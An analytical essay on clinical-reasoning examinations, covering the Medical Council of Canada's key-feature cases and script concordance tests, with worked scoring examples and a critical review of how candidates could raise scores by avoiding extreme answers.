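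The evidence on the examination's content is the most reassuring. In 1995, Bordage and colleagues asked the directors of student placements across Canada about its key features, and the directors endorsed 92% of them. When shown only the problem, the patient's age and the clinical situation, the directors proposed 94% of the committee's key features themselves. Experts who disagree about how to work through a case can apparently still agree on its decisive steps, at least when they teach similar students in the same country.

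A scoring key can be wrong despite agreement about which steps matter. In the bleeding case, a candidate who chooses transvaginal ultrasound loses the point for ultrasound, which is a quarter of the marks. Yet obstetricians now generally regard that scan as safe in placenta previa and more accurate than an abdominal scan. A short key is easier to check and update than a PMP's long list of weights, but each mistake in it affects more of the score.

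Reliability is more modest than the argument for short problems would suggest. The Canadian guidelines report a reliability of about 0.70 for 32 cases in three and a half hours. By the Spearman-Brown formula, scores on any two cases then correlate at only about 0.07, so each case seems to carry little information. The Council calls the result a "huge increase" over PMPs, but ten PMPs would have matched it if scores on any two of them correlated at 0.19. The real correlation was probably lower, since Farmer and Page describe the reliability of PMPs as very low.

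The Council estimates that 45 to 50 cases would raise reliability to 0.80. Starting from exactly 0.70, the formula gives 55 cases, or about six hours of testing at six and a half minutes per case. Farmer and Page cite a more optimistic estimate, a potential reliability of 0.8 in four hours. Some examinations have been more reliable than the Canadian one. The difference may come from the candidates rather than the questions, because reliability depends on how much candidates differ, and graduates of accredited medical schools are a fairly uniform group. Trudel, Bordage and Downing (2008) obtained high reliability with only nine cases, in a study that included both general and specialist surgeons.

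Unlike many tests of reasoning, the key-feature format has evidence about what doctors did years later. McNamara, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Constructing validity evidence from a pilot key-features assessment of clinical decision-making*, summarise work by Robyn Tamblyn's group, which compared Canadian doctors' examination scores with their later records. Key-feature scores were related to complaints to medical regulators and to whether patients kept taking their blood pressure medicine. The Canadian guidelines call the format the best predictor of future complaints, but this is a generous reading of the 2007 study they cite, which was mainly about a separate clinical skills examination. Doctors who do well on one examination also tend to do well on others, so to establish that key features add something, researchers would have to show that key-feature scores predict complaints among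 doctors with equal multiple-choice scores.

Key-feature scores also respond to teaching. Doucet and colleagues (1998) compared two ways of teaching practising doctors about headache, and three months later the two groups' mean scores differed by 25%.

There is less evidence on response process. Studies that Bordage and Page reviewed suggest that key-feature cases call for more elaborate thinking than factual questions do. That is a low standard, because candidates could think hard about a case and still choose the right option because of a hint in the menu.

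Even less is known about the consequences of using the format. In 2005 Farmer and Page asked for research on how it affects the way candidates prepare. In 2018 Bordage and Page still listed the consequences of testing as an area with limited evidence. Students may have learned to look for the decisive step in each case, or memorised lists of likely key features, as American candidates memorised questions for the history checklist.

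### A newer examination for cerebral palsy

McNamara and colleagues wrote a key-feature examination so that they could test whether an online course improved doctors' decisions in diagnosing cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that begins in infancy. Specialists can often recognise it before a baby is six months old, but in rich countries the diagnosis typically comes between 12 and 24 months.

An expert panel wrote 21 cases. Nineteen doctors began the pilot and ten finished. Only one took less than the planned 90 minutes, and seven said the time it took was unacceptable. The researchers then cut the examination to 11 cases. Its internal consistency, which estimates reliability from how consistently people do across the cases, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82.

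A reliability of 0.82 is surprisingly good for an examination cut almost in half. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts that removing cases at random would have lowered it to about 0.72. The researchers avoided that drop by removing mostly cases that poorly separated high scorers from low scorers, and they calculated the new figure from the same ten doctors' answers. Some of the removed cases were probably weak, but others may only have looked weak because of how those ten doctors happened to answer. The short version would probably be less reliable with a new group of doctors, and ten doctors are too few for a precise estimate in any case.

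An independent marker and the research team agreed on 88.3% of scores in the first round and 95.2% in the second, after they had met to refine the key. The second figure shows that people can learn to apply the key consistently, but not how well a new marker would do with new answers.

McNamara and colleagues plan to compare the scores with national registers of children with cerebral palsy to see whether high scorers diagnose the condition earlier. They consider a link between the scores and real diagnoses plausible but say there is no accepted evidence for it yet.

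### Menus, typed answers and the end of the Canadian version

Menus can cue candidates here just as they did in PMPs, and the cerebral palsy pilot gives a rough idea of the effect. Doctors' average scores were almost the same on typed questions (0.56) and menu questions (0.55), but the typed questions were much better at separating strong candidates from weak ones. The index of discrimination, which is higher when candidates with high overall scores do better on a question than those with low scores, averaged 0.32 for typed questions and 0.18 for menus. Ten doctors are too few to be conclusive, but studies of the Canadian examination found the same pattern, especially near the pass mark, where discrimination matters most.

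One question in a case can also give away the answer to another. In the bleeding case, the words "pelvic ultrasound" in the second question might help a candidate stuck on the diagnosis in the first. The Council therefore did not let candidates return to a case after completing it, and the guidelines advise writers to split a case in two when one question reveals too much about the next.

Typed answers take a lot of work to mark. According to the *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2024*, two doctors marked each one independently, and a third settled any disagreement. By then the decision-making part had 38 cases and took up to three and a half hours, in addition to up to four hours of multiple-choice questions.

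In June 2023 the Council announced in *Changes to the MCCQE Part I in 2025* (2023) that it would remove the key-feature part, whose format the examination had done much to establish. The October 2024 session was the last to include it. Since April 2025 the examination has consisted of 230 multiple-choice questions, and the appointment has lasted six and a half hours instead of nine, as the Council had set out in *Update from the MCC on upcoming activities* (2024). The Medical Council of Canada (2026) shortened the examination's name in April 2026 but did not change its structure.

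The Council's reasons were a shorter day for candidates and faster results. Its *Technical report on the 2025 standard-setting exercise for the MCCQE Part I* (2025) cites research in which candidates felt more tired during longer examinations, though their performance did not always decline. The Council said that multiple-choice questions would still assess clinical decision-making and that validity would stay the same, and it did not say that the key-feature cases had failed.

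The announcement offers no evidence for this, and one of the Council's aims in 1992 was to avoid relying on multiple-choice questions alone. It may still be right about most decisions. A good multiple-choice question can describe a bleeding patient and ask for the next step, and Norcini and colleagues had found that PMPs added little to such questions. But a question that allows only one answer cannot detect a candidate's habit of ordering everything, which the hidden limit of six was meant to catch.

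The Council still uses menus with several right answers in another test, for internationally trained doctors who want to practise family medicine, described in *TDM Examination*. Candidates select their answers rather than typing them. In one sample question, they choose three common side effects of a Parkinson's drug from a list of 13. *TDM Examination multiple-choice and short-menu questions* states that wrong answers carry no penalty and advises candidates to answer even when unsure. Fixing the number of selections prevents over-selection without a penalty, but it also reveals how many right answers there are, which doctors don't know when they see a patient.

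### Right decisions for wrong reasons

Under the Canadian guidelines, question writers should ask about actions and decisions and leave out the reasoning behind them. So two candidates who avoid the pelvic examination get the same point, even if one knows it could kill the patient and the other thinks of it as the obstetrician's job. The second candidate might do the examination on a night when no obstetrician is free.

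Using many cases partly addresses this, because a candidate who is merely lucky will not stay lucky for 32 cases. But the examination is poorly suited to detecting a candidate who relies on a bad rule that usually works. The guidelines recommend mostly typical patients, and such a rule gives the right answer on those. They recommend this because nearly all graduating students fail on unusual patients, so those cases don't separate strong students from weak ones.

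An examiner could ask doctors how they reasoned. In chart-stimulated recall, the examiner reads a doctor's notes on a real patient, then asks about the thinking behind them. *Clinical reasoning assessment methods* (Daniel, Rencic and Durning, 2019) gives a time of 25 to 35 minutes per patient. Three and a half hours would therefore cover six to eight patients, compared with 32 key-feature cases. With so few patients, the score would depend heavily on which ones came up. It would also depend on the examiner's own views about how to reason.

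Key-feature scoring falls between judging only the answer and judging every step, as the earlier drug calculation shows. If the only key feature is the final pump rate, Solution A gets full marks despite its two tenfold errors. An examiner who knows that people often make mistakes when converting units can make the conversion a key feature too. Solution A then loses that point and Solution B earns it, so each scores 0.5. Neither can gain by adding true but useless steps, since those earn no marks. Rubrics for medical AI models that list required points work similarly, although their lists are often longer. Key-feature scoring avoids rewarding padding by ignoring most of what the candidate does, so a serious error also loses no marks if it occurs in a step that nobody thought to make a key feature.

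## The script concordance test: agreement with a panel of experts

A script concordance test (SCT) scores doctors and students on how they interpret new findings, one at a time, by comparing their answers with those of a panel of experienced clinicians. Bernard Charlin and colleagues introduced it around 2000. It is for the many cases in which experts draw different conclusions from the same finding, unlike key-feature examinations, which work when experts agree on the decisive steps in a case.

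### The questions and the scoring key

*Script concordance testing* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2013), a guide for medical teachers, gives an example in which a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two weeks of intermittent vertigo. She feels well between attacks. Candidates answer three questions about her.

| If you were thinking of | And then you find | This diagnosis becomes |
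|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo | Her attacks last 30 minutes | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
| Transient ischaemic attacks | She has a history of high blood pressure | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
| Ménière's disease | She recently had a skin lesion removed | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |

Positional vertigo is an inner-ear disorder in which moving the head triggers a spell of spinning. Transient ischaemic attacks are brief interruptions of the blood supply to part of the brain, and Ménière's disease is an inner-ear disorder that also affects hearing. An answer of −2 means the finding rules out the diagnosis or nearly does, 0 means it makes no difference, and +2 means the diagnosis is now certain or almost certain. A good candidate should recognise that the skin lesion is irrelevant. Candidates treat each row separately, so they ignore the 30-minute attacks when answering the second row. Other scenarios use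 the same layout to ask whether a finding makes a test or treatment more appropriate.

The format is based on illness scripts, and each question asks how well one finding fits the script for the named disease. People with better-developed scripts should judge this fit more like experienced doctors. Gagnon and colleagues tested part of the theory in 2006 by timing people's answers. People answered faster when a finding was highly typical of the disease or incompatible with it than when it was unusual. Script theory predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that people answer easy questions quickly.

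Each question supplies both the diagnosis and the finding, so candidates never have to think of a diagnosis or decide what to look for. Lubarsky and colleagues accept this and say it is, in a sense, misleading to claim that the test evaluates clinical reasoning. This is a large omission, because Neufeld and colleagues had linked training to thinking of the right disease.

To make the scoring key, panellists take the test alone, under the same conditions as the candidates. Under the usual rule, called aggregate scoring, the credit for each answer is:

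credit = number of panellists who chose the answer ÷ number who chose the commonest answer

Wan, Tor and Hudson (2020), in *Examining response process validity of script concordance testing*, work this out for a panel of ten.

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists who chose it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Calculation | 0 ÷ 7 | 0 ÷ 7 | 1 ÷ 7 | 2 ÷ 7 | 7 ÷ 7 |
| Credit | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1 |

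A candidate's total is the average credit across all questions, as a percentage. The ten panellists would average 77% on this question, since three of them disagree with the majority. To score 100%, a candidate would have to agree with the majority on every question, which few experts do.

If only one answer earned credit, a candidate who agreed with two of the ten experts would get the same 0 as a candidate who agreed with none. Partial credit avoids this by giving the first candidate some points. Lubarsky and colleagues treat the most common answer as the standard, and the minority answers as differences of interpretation that may still be clinically valuable.

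*Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends keeping many of the questions on which experts disagree, which writers of multiple-choice tests usually discard. Questions that divide the panel somewhat are better at separating experienced candidates from inexperienced ones. A question on which all the panelists agree works like ordinary multiple choice, and one where their answers spread across the whole scale is probably ambiguous. In published studies, test developers removed about a quarter of their questions after looking at the answers.

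### Experience, pass marks and reliability

In 2011, Charlin, Stuart Lubarsky and colleagues reviewed the evidence for the test, sorting it by the five sources Cook and Hatala use. They found moderate to strong support in several categories, including evidence that scores rise consistently with training, but the evidence about how candidates reach their answers was weak.

The rise can be small. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, Wan, Tor and Hudson (2019) gave the same 40 questions to Australian students and doctors.

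| Group | Number of people | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Final-year medical students | 105 | 64.9% |
| Junior doctors training in general practice | 19 | 68.4% |
| Experienced general practitioners (GPs) | 13 | 70.4% |
| Panel of specialists who set the key | 17 | 79.4% |

The experienced GPs outscored the students by 5.5 percentage points, or about two questions out of 40. If the students' scores followed a normal distribution, about one student in five did better than the average GP. The junior doctors' scores did not differ significantly from either group's. The true gap between GPs and students may be larger, because the students had practised the format and were taking an exam that counted, while the doctors were volunteers with nothing at stake.

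The panel's lead over the GPs was larger than the GPs' lead over the students. Part of the panel's lead arises because each panellist's own vote counts towards the key. In the panel of ten above, scoring each member against the other nine would lower their average from 77% to 73%. The panellists were also specialists, who may interpret some findings differently from equally competent GPs. So a GP's score may partly reflect how much the GP thinks like a hospital specialist.

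In five cohorts at the same school, the average score rose from 64.0% in the third year to 68.9% in the fourth and final year. This gain was almost as large as the difference between students and experienced GPs. Some of it may come from getting used to the questions. At another Australian university, sixth-year students scored lower than fifth-years. Wan and colleagues point out that the sixth-years had less practice with the format and were taking a test that did not count.

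*Assessing decision-making skills with the Script Concordance Test (SCT) in clinical neurology* also reports that experts scored significantly higher than students, and presents this as evidence about response process. The difference belongs under relations to other variables, because it shows that experts agree with the panel more often but not how they reached their answers.

The panel's scores can also be used to set the pass mark. One proposal puts it two standard deviations below the panel's average, or four for beginners. In the 2019 study the panel's standard deviation was 10.8 points, so the two-deviation rule gives a pass mark of 57.8%, and about one in eight of the final-year students would fail. The four-deviation rule gives 36.2%, and almost nobody would fail. Lubarsky and colleagues concede that such a pass mark isn't tied to any clear definition of competence.

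Much of the test's appeal is its speed. Fournier and colleagues report internal consistency above 0.75 from a one-hour test with 60 questions on 20 cases. The Canadian key-feature examination needed far more time to reach a slightly lower figure. The neurology test reached 0.85, and the shorter papers at Wan's school ranged from 0.62 to 0.86.

But internal consistency covers only some sources of error. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reviewed the reliability studies and found that researchers had generally ignored error from differences between panels, between members of the same panel, and between sittings by the same candidate. A habit of avoiding −2 and +2 can also raise internal consistency, as habitual thoroughness could with PMPs. Neither Bordage, who co-invented key-feature examinations,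 nor Charlin was a neutral reviewer.

### Students' reasons for their answers

Wan's group then looked for the missing evidence about response process. In the 2020 study, 209 students answered 11 to 15 questions each and wrote down their reasoning before choosing a number. The reasoning was sound for 1,673 of the 1,679 answers that earned full credit and faulty for 312 of the 315 that earned none.

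These rates are far better than any the Dutch or Munich researchers found, probably in part because of the method. Wan judged all the explanations by himself and sorted them into categories that depended partly on whether the answer had earned credit, so he probably knew this when he judged the reasoning, much as the Dutch reviewers knew how each case had ended. The questions were practice items, and earlier students may have passed some of them on. The researchers had also discarded or rewritten any question on which the panel's answers were evenly split or widely scattered, which are the questions where a good score would be least informative about reasoning.

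The account of one question also fits poorly with the study's totals. In the question, a man has had upper abdominal pain for three days, and antacids relieve it. The panel thought this made an endoscopy much less appropriate. Wan and colleagues report that "a significant number" of students assumed the pain was persistent or recurrent, chose the opposite answer and got no credit. The researchers classify these answers as sound reasoning without credit, but they count only three such answers in the whole study.

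Even if every judgement was right, the results for partial credit count against the test. Wan found the reasoning sound in 696 of the 700 answers that earned partial credit, so about a quarter of all the answers lost marks despite sound reasoning. Two students who reason equally well can get different scores because one of them happens to agree with the smaller group of experts.

Power and colleagues had earlier asked paediatric trainees to explain their answers to six cases. They found correct answers with incorrect reasoning, sound reasoning behind answers that earned less than full credit, and trainees who had misread the question. They didn't give rates comparable to Wan's, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Wan's findings suggest that these problems, though real, are rare among students answering carefully screened questions.

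Gawad, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How do cognitive processes influence script concordance test responses?*, interviewed ten residents and five surgeons about how they had chosen their answers. The doctors relied on scripts when they had relevant experience and reasoned deliberately when they didn't, roughly as the theory predicts. But their answers also depended on how they understood particular words, whether they agreed with the proposed treatment, and whether they wanted to appear confident or humble. Two surgeons with the same view of a finding could therefore give different answers, with the one who wanted to appear humble choosing +1 and the other +2.

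### The panellists' reasons

The panel's answers become the answer key, so the panel's reasoning needs checking too. In *Experts' responses in script concordance tests*, Lineberry, Hornos and colleagues (2019) had ten Argentine gastroenterologists who had served on a panel answer 15 of the cases again nine months later and explain their answers.

The doctors' new answers matched their old ones only modestly, with a weighted kappa of 0.33, a statistic that counts near misses as partial agreement. In 20% of instances they said they would not normally consider the proposed action, and in 36% they would have wanted more information first.

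Experts who gave the same answer often had different views of the case. Groups that agreed on how a finding changed the suitability of an action disagreed 89% of the time about how suitable it had been beforehand. Suppose one doctor thinks a biopsy is almost pointless and another thinks it nearly essential. If both answer +1 after a new blood result, their answers count as agreement, but the first doctor may still not do the biopsy.

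These results weaken the argument for partial credit. Aggregate scoring treats a minority answer as another legitimate view, but some minority answers may come from an expert who would answer differently on another day. A panel's combined votes are steadier than any one member's, so the key is probably more stable than a kappa of 0.33 suggests. Even so, the votes don't show whether a minority answer was a considered dissent or a lapse. Developers who collect human judgements on the steps of a model's reasoning have the same problem when their labellers disagree. Asking some labellers to judge the same steps twice would show how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences of opinion.

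Wan and colleagues reply that the gastroenterologists' cases were complex and controversial, and that panels are less likely to be inconsistent on simple scenarios like their own. That is plausible, but it is an odd defence of a test meant for uncertain situations, because simpler scenarios make the questions more like ordinary multiple choice.

### Contradictory credit and the choice of panel

In their 2013 paper, Lineberry and colleagues also objected that aggregate scoring makes the key logically inconsistent. Suppose four of ten panellists think a finding makes a diagnosis less likely (−1), two think it makes no difference (0), and four think it makes the diagnosis more likely (+1). Candidates who answer −1 and candidates who answer +1 all get full credit, although they believe opposite things about the finding, while those who choose the middle position, 0, get only half.

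Test developers can remove questions that split a panel so badly, as Wan's group did, but milder contradictions remain. If eight of 15 panellists answer +1 and one answers −2, a candidate who answers −2 still earns 0.125 of a mark. Lubarsky and colleagues cite a study in which deleting such stray answers made no significant difference to reliability when the panel had more than 15 members. Stray answers therefore probably have little effect on how candidates rank, but a candidate can still earn marks for an answer that the rest of the panel thinks is badly wrong.

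A different panel can also produce a different key. Suppose 60% of all specialists would answer +1 to a question and 40% would answer +2. A panel of 15 drawn at random will have a majority for +2 about 21% of the time. Partial credit reduces the effect of this sampling error. If the panel splits eight to seven for +2, a candidate who answers +1 still gets 0.88, but would get 0 if only one answer counted as right. Over 60 questions, much of the random error should average out.

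Real panels aren't random samples, though. The guidelines recommend 15 to 20 panellists for an important examination and say that more would add little, but adding panellists from the same hospital doesn't remove a habit they all share. In the 2020 study at Wan's school, the panellists also taught the students, so some of the agreement may come from preferences the students learned from them. The Argentine gastroenterologists often answered with the resources and limits of their own workplaces in mind. A doctor with an MRI scanner on site and a doctor three hours from the nearest one could reasonably disagree about whether to order a scan.

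*Pain Management in Older Adults* describes a recent test whose answer key was set by 13 geriatricians. It interprets the scores as agreement with combined expert opinion, not with an external standard. A teacher can defend that interpretation without showing that the geriatricians were right, but a medical school that fails students on the score would need evidence beyond their agreement with the panel.

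### Counting votes and weighing reasons

Custers (2018), in *The script concordance test*, calls the key a milder form of the appeal to numbers, the fallacy that something is true because most people believe it. The comparison is a little unfair, since the panellists are experienced clinicians and agreement among experts is some evidence that an answer is right. Other examinations also rely on expert agreement, but the committees that write key-feature cases have to decide why a step is critical. Script concordance panellists usually answer alone, and nobody asks them for a reason.

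The 2013 guide inadvertently shows how the scoring method can give a correct answer no credit. To illustrate the arithmetic, Lubarsky and colleagues imagine 15 panellists answering the first vertigo question, the one about attacks lasting 30 minutes. Eight choose +1, five choose +2 and two choose 0. But attacks of positional vertigo usually last less than a minute, so 30-minute attacks make that diagnosis less likely. A student who knows this and answers −1 or −2 would score zero. The formula would give the same scores if a real panel made this mistake.

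Custers also thinks it may be unethical to take marks from a student who agrees with a minority of the experts, since the test's design assumes that those experts are not demonstrably wrong. The student may feel punished by what supporters call partial credit, and learns only that more experts chose another number. Custers would therefore keep the test out of examinations that decide who passes and use it in teaching, perhaps as a contest to find the student who thinks most like an experienced clinician.

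When the Argentine gastroenterologists saw their colleagues' explanations, they changed their preferred answer in 30 of 150 instances. A scoring key based on these revised answers might have been quite different from the one based on their first votes.

Perdrix et al. (2026) asked for reasons while building the key. Sixteen experienced physiotherapists answered 21 questions and briefly justified each answer. Of the 336 answers, 37 (11%) conflicted with the justification or lacked clear support from it. In 20 of those, the physiotherapist had written too little to tell whether the two matched, which leaves 17 (5%) with better evidence of a mismatch. Even 5% is many times the rate of unsound reasoning that Wan found behind students' credited answers. Experienced physiotherapists are unlikely to be that much more careless than students, so the difference probably reflects stricter checking.

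The researchers also used a statistical model to find answers that were surprising given the expert's other answers and those of the rest of the panel. The model flagged 11 answers but missed all six of the clearest mismatches. It did identify one physiotherapist who repeatedly disagreed with the others and gave consistent reasons. Two researchers independently judged those answers clinically wrong. Reading the justifications had not exposed the problem, because a person can argue coherently from a false belief.

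Perdrix et al. recommend using both checks and removing the faulty answers before scoring candidates. This answers part of Custers's objection, because a vote would count only if a reason supported it. The checks take more work than collecting numbers, and someone still has to decide which dissenters are wrong. The study did not test whether the cleaned key gave candidates better scores.

### Rival diagnoses and the meaning of the scale

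Each question names one diagnosis, but doctors usually weigh several. Suppose a patient has either positional vertigo or Ménière's disease, each with a probability of 50%. Suppose also that nausea accompanies the attacks in 60% of patients with positional vertigo and 90% of those with Ménière's. If the patient reports nausea, the probability of positional vertigo becomes

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.4

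Nausea is typical of positional vertigo, but here it makes that diagnosis less likely because it is even more typical of the alternative. A candidate who considers only positional vertigo would answer +1, and one who compares the two diagnoses would answer −1. Custers says the test appears to encourage looking only at the named diagnosis, which psychologists call pseudodiagnosticity. In an earlier study, he and colleagues found that many students and experts knew they should consider the alternatives, so both kinds of candidate probably exist.

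Clarence Kreiter argued in *The response process validity of a script concordance test item* (2012) that no firm evidence linked how candidates answer to the interpretation of clinical data. Charlin's group replied in *Script concordance test item response process* (Lubarsky, Gagnon and Charlin, 2012) by distinguishing judgements of probability from judgements of typicality, and suggested think-aloud studies to find out which kind candidates make. If the test is about typicality, as script theory implies, then +1 is the right answer for nausea. But the scale is worded in terms of likelihood, and a candidate who takes that wording literally would lose marks for calculating the likelihood more accurately.

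The wording of the scale also varies. If a finding raises the probability of a disease from 2% to 20%, the answer could be +2, +1 or −1, depending on the version. Wan's version defines +2 as "much more likely", which fits a tenfold increase. In the 2013 guide, +2 means certain or almost certain, so the answer would be +1. Fournier and colleagues label −1 "unlikely", which still describes a disease at 20%. Candidates in one examination see only one version, but they can still read it differently, because reasoning about the patient doesn't determine where "almost ruled out" begins. Custers gives the example of a student who puts a diagnosis at 10% and doesn't consider it ruled out, when most of the panel does.

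The midpoint has the same difficulty. Hearing loss points to Ménière's disease and so makes positional vertigo less likely, but a candidate might answer 0 because hearing loss isn't a feature of positional vertigo. Fournier and colleagues reserve 0 for findings that make no difference and warn that it is "not a shelter" for candidates without a clear opinion. A candidate who has no idea what hearing loss means can still choose 0, and the answer sheet won't distinguish them from one who judged that it makes no difference.

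## Raising a script concordance score without clinical knowledge

A candidate who doesn't know what hearing loss implies can choose 0 and often earn credit. An invented three-question test with a panel of ten shows how much credit this can earn.

| | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's answers to question 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Panel's answers to question 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
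| Panel's answers to question 3 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Credit on question 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Credit on question 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Credit on question 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Score for giving this answer every time | 7% | 51% | 73% | 51% | 7% |

A candidate who answers 0 to all three questions scores 73%, even though 0 is the panel's most common answer to only one of them. The candidate gets 0.6 points on each of the other two because a cautious minority of the panel chose 0. Answering at random scores 38% on average.

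A student who understands all three findings but likes to sound definite might answer +2, −2 and 0, which gets every direction right but scores 47%. A more reserved student with the same understanding might answer +1, −1 and 0 and score 100%. Some of that gap could reflect knowledge, since a doctor should be able to tell suggestive findings from conclusive ones. But Gawad and colleagues found that the choice between +1 and +2 can also depend on how confident someone wants to appear, and to that extent the gap is construct-irrelevant variance.

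### Why the middle of the scale pays

Lineberry and colleagues blame the low credit for answers at the ends of the scale on a statistical artefact of the format, combined with the way developers select questions.

The artefact arises because answers close to the panel's most common answer earn partial credit, and 0 has neighbours on both sides while +2 has only one. Suppose each of the five answers is the most common equally often, and an answer one step from the most common earns 0.4, two steps away earns 0.1, and anything further earns nothing. Even on this balanced test, always choosing 0 scores 40%, always choosing +1 or always choosing −1 scores 38%, and always choosing +2 or always choosing −2 scores only 30%.

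Real tests are unbalanced, partly because developers discard questions on which the whole panel agrees. In *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students*, a study of trainee physiotherapists, the researchers discarded such questions as poorly written and too straightforward. Experts are probably most likely to agree completely when a finding is decisive, as when a biopsy shows cancer, and the answer to those questions is +2 or −2. If each of the five answers were the panel's most common choice equally often, these two would together account for 40% of questions. In three published tests, they accounted for 15%, 16% and 29%.

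### How much a fixed answer earns on real tests

To measure the effect, Lineberry and colleagues took real candidates' answers to a kidney medicine test that Bland, Kreiter and Gordon (2005) had used to compare scoring rules in *The psychometric properties of five scoring methods*. They changed every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1, so no answer changed direction. The average score rose from 49.5% to 69.2%, according to Wan's (2020) doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Validity of Script Concordance Testing to Assess the Clinical Reasoning*. A candidate who answered 0 to every question would have scored 57.6%, more than most of the real candidates originally scored. Lineberry and colleagues concluded that examiners should not use aggregate scoring.

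That calculation used only one test, whose panel had eight members, about half the recommended minimum. A small panel makes the key noisier, which lowers the scores of people who know the medicine and makes a fixed answer look better by comparison. *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) therefore repeated the calculation on three tests with larger panels. Lubarsky had helped write the guidelines for the format, so the group had no obvious wish to find a flaw in it.

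| Test | Panel size | Average of all examinees | Always 0 | Standard deviations below average | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 0.7 | 35.8 |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9 | 53.2 | 1.7 | 35.9 |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1 | 51.7 | 2.2 | 42.6 |

The weakness was smaller than in 2013. Always answering 0 had beaten the average by eight points on the kidney test, but here it scored seven to 16 points below the average. The worst result was in radiation oncology, where the 70 clerks (medical students on clinical placements) averaged 51.6, so a typical clerk scored no better than someone who had not read the questions. The residents averaged 71.2, so the test still distinguished them from the clerks and from someone answering without reading.

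Whether a candidate could pass this way depends on the pass mark. If examiners fail everyone more than two standard deviations below the average examinee, a candidate who always answers 0 passes in radiation oncology and neurology but narrowly fails in surgery. Wan's medical school used a more lenient pass mark, four standard deviations below the panel's average. On its 2012 final-year paper, a student who answered 0 to all 40 questions would have scored 51.3% and passed.

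### What real candidates do

Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that anyone had used the strategy. Neither clerks nor residents chose 0 more often than the panel did in any of the three tests. Group averages could hide a few candidates who relied on the strategy, but not widespread use.

Custers accepts that no one would answer 0 throughout, but argues that candidates would be more tempted to answer the questions they know and choose 0 for the rest. The radiation oncology figures give a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a clerk knows the panel's most common answer to a quarter of the questions. Guessing the others at random gives an expected score of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.358, or 52%, about what the real clerks averaged. Answering 0 to the others gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.522, or 64%, which is above the average for clerks and residents together. This estimate assumes that answering 0 scores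 as well on the questions the clerk can't answer as on the whole test. Nobody would notice the strategy, because the clerk's answer sheet would contain plenty of answers other than 0.

Avoiding the extremes is harder to rule out. Wan looked at 660 students and counted those whose share of middle answers (−1, 0 or +1) exceeded the panel's by 15% or more. In the lowest-scoring quarter, 55% met this definition, compared with 30% in the highest. Wan suggests that weaker students may lack the confidence to choose extreme answers, and notes that they gained nothing by avoiding them. But by then the school had rebalanced its test papers so that the panel's most common answer was extreme on about half of the questions. Avoiding the extremes on such a paper automatically lowers a student's score, so the link with low scores does not show that weak knowledge caused the avoidance. The share of students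 who met the definition also rose from about 15% in 2013 to 61% in 2014, which suggests that the result depended heavily on the test paper.

People under pressure may even move away from the response style that scores better. De Leng studied 317 medical school applicants who took the same situational judgement test twice, once with little at stake and once with their places depending on it. Such tests ask people to rate possible responses to a situation. With more at stake, the applicants gave more extreme ratings, and their scores rose only under scoring methods that corrected for such habits. Yet coaching in response style has raised scores on situational judgement tests considerably. Candidates apparently don't discover the higher-scoring style by themselves, but they can learn it from someone who knows it.

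### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious fix is to include fewer questions whose most common answer is 0. The radiation oncology data began with 22 of these, and Lubarsky and colleagues removed them one at a time. The score for always answering 0 did not fall two standard deviations below the average until only six were left, just under 7% of the original number of all questions. Internal consistency fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87.

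Removing questions whose answer is 0 narrows what the test covers. These questions test whether a doctor can recognise an irrelevant finding, such as the skin lesion in the patient with vertigo, and few other examinations do this. Developers who already discard up to a quarter of their questions would also have to write still more to cover the same medicine. Removal doesn't fully solve the problem either, because partial credit remains. Always answering 0 still earned 27.7% after all 22 of these questions were removed.

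Adding questions with extreme answers also reduces the advantage that partial credit gives to candidates who avoid extremes. In *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014), 26 trainees took two one-hour tests on lung disease and critical care. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones raised the scores of the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation on both tests. That probably overstates what a candidate could expect to gain, since low scorers are disproportionately people whose extreme answers happened to earn little credit. The advantage disappeared in hypothetical tests where the panel's most common answer was extreme for half of the questions. It persisted under consensus scoring, which gives credit only for the most common answer. This makes sense, because if the most common answer is rarely extreme, a candidate loses little by never choosing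 an extreme one, with or without partial credit.

*Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018) reports that Wan's school adopted the same remedy in 2013. On the eight exam papers from 2013 to 2016, always answering 0 would have earned between 14% and 35%. Making extreme answers milder had raised the scores of the weakest tenth of third-year students by five points in 2012, but it now lowered the weakest tenth's average on every paper, though one of the drops was small enough to be chance. Only two papers predate the change, so the comparison is uneven, but the effect shifted in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

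This repair also lets examiners keep more questions about irrelevant findings. On two of the rebalanced papers, 0 was the most common answer to eight of the 40 questions, and always answering 0 scored 26% and 28%. When the radiation oncology test had about the same proportion of such questions, always answering 0 scored 48%. The difference must come from the other questions, where 0 earns almost no credit if the panel's answers cluster around +2 or −2.

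But examiners then need many findings that nearly settle a question, even though the test is meant to assess judgement under uncertainty. The 2013 guide recommends milder labels at the ends of the scale, which can help because a panel will choose "much more likely" far more readily than "certain".

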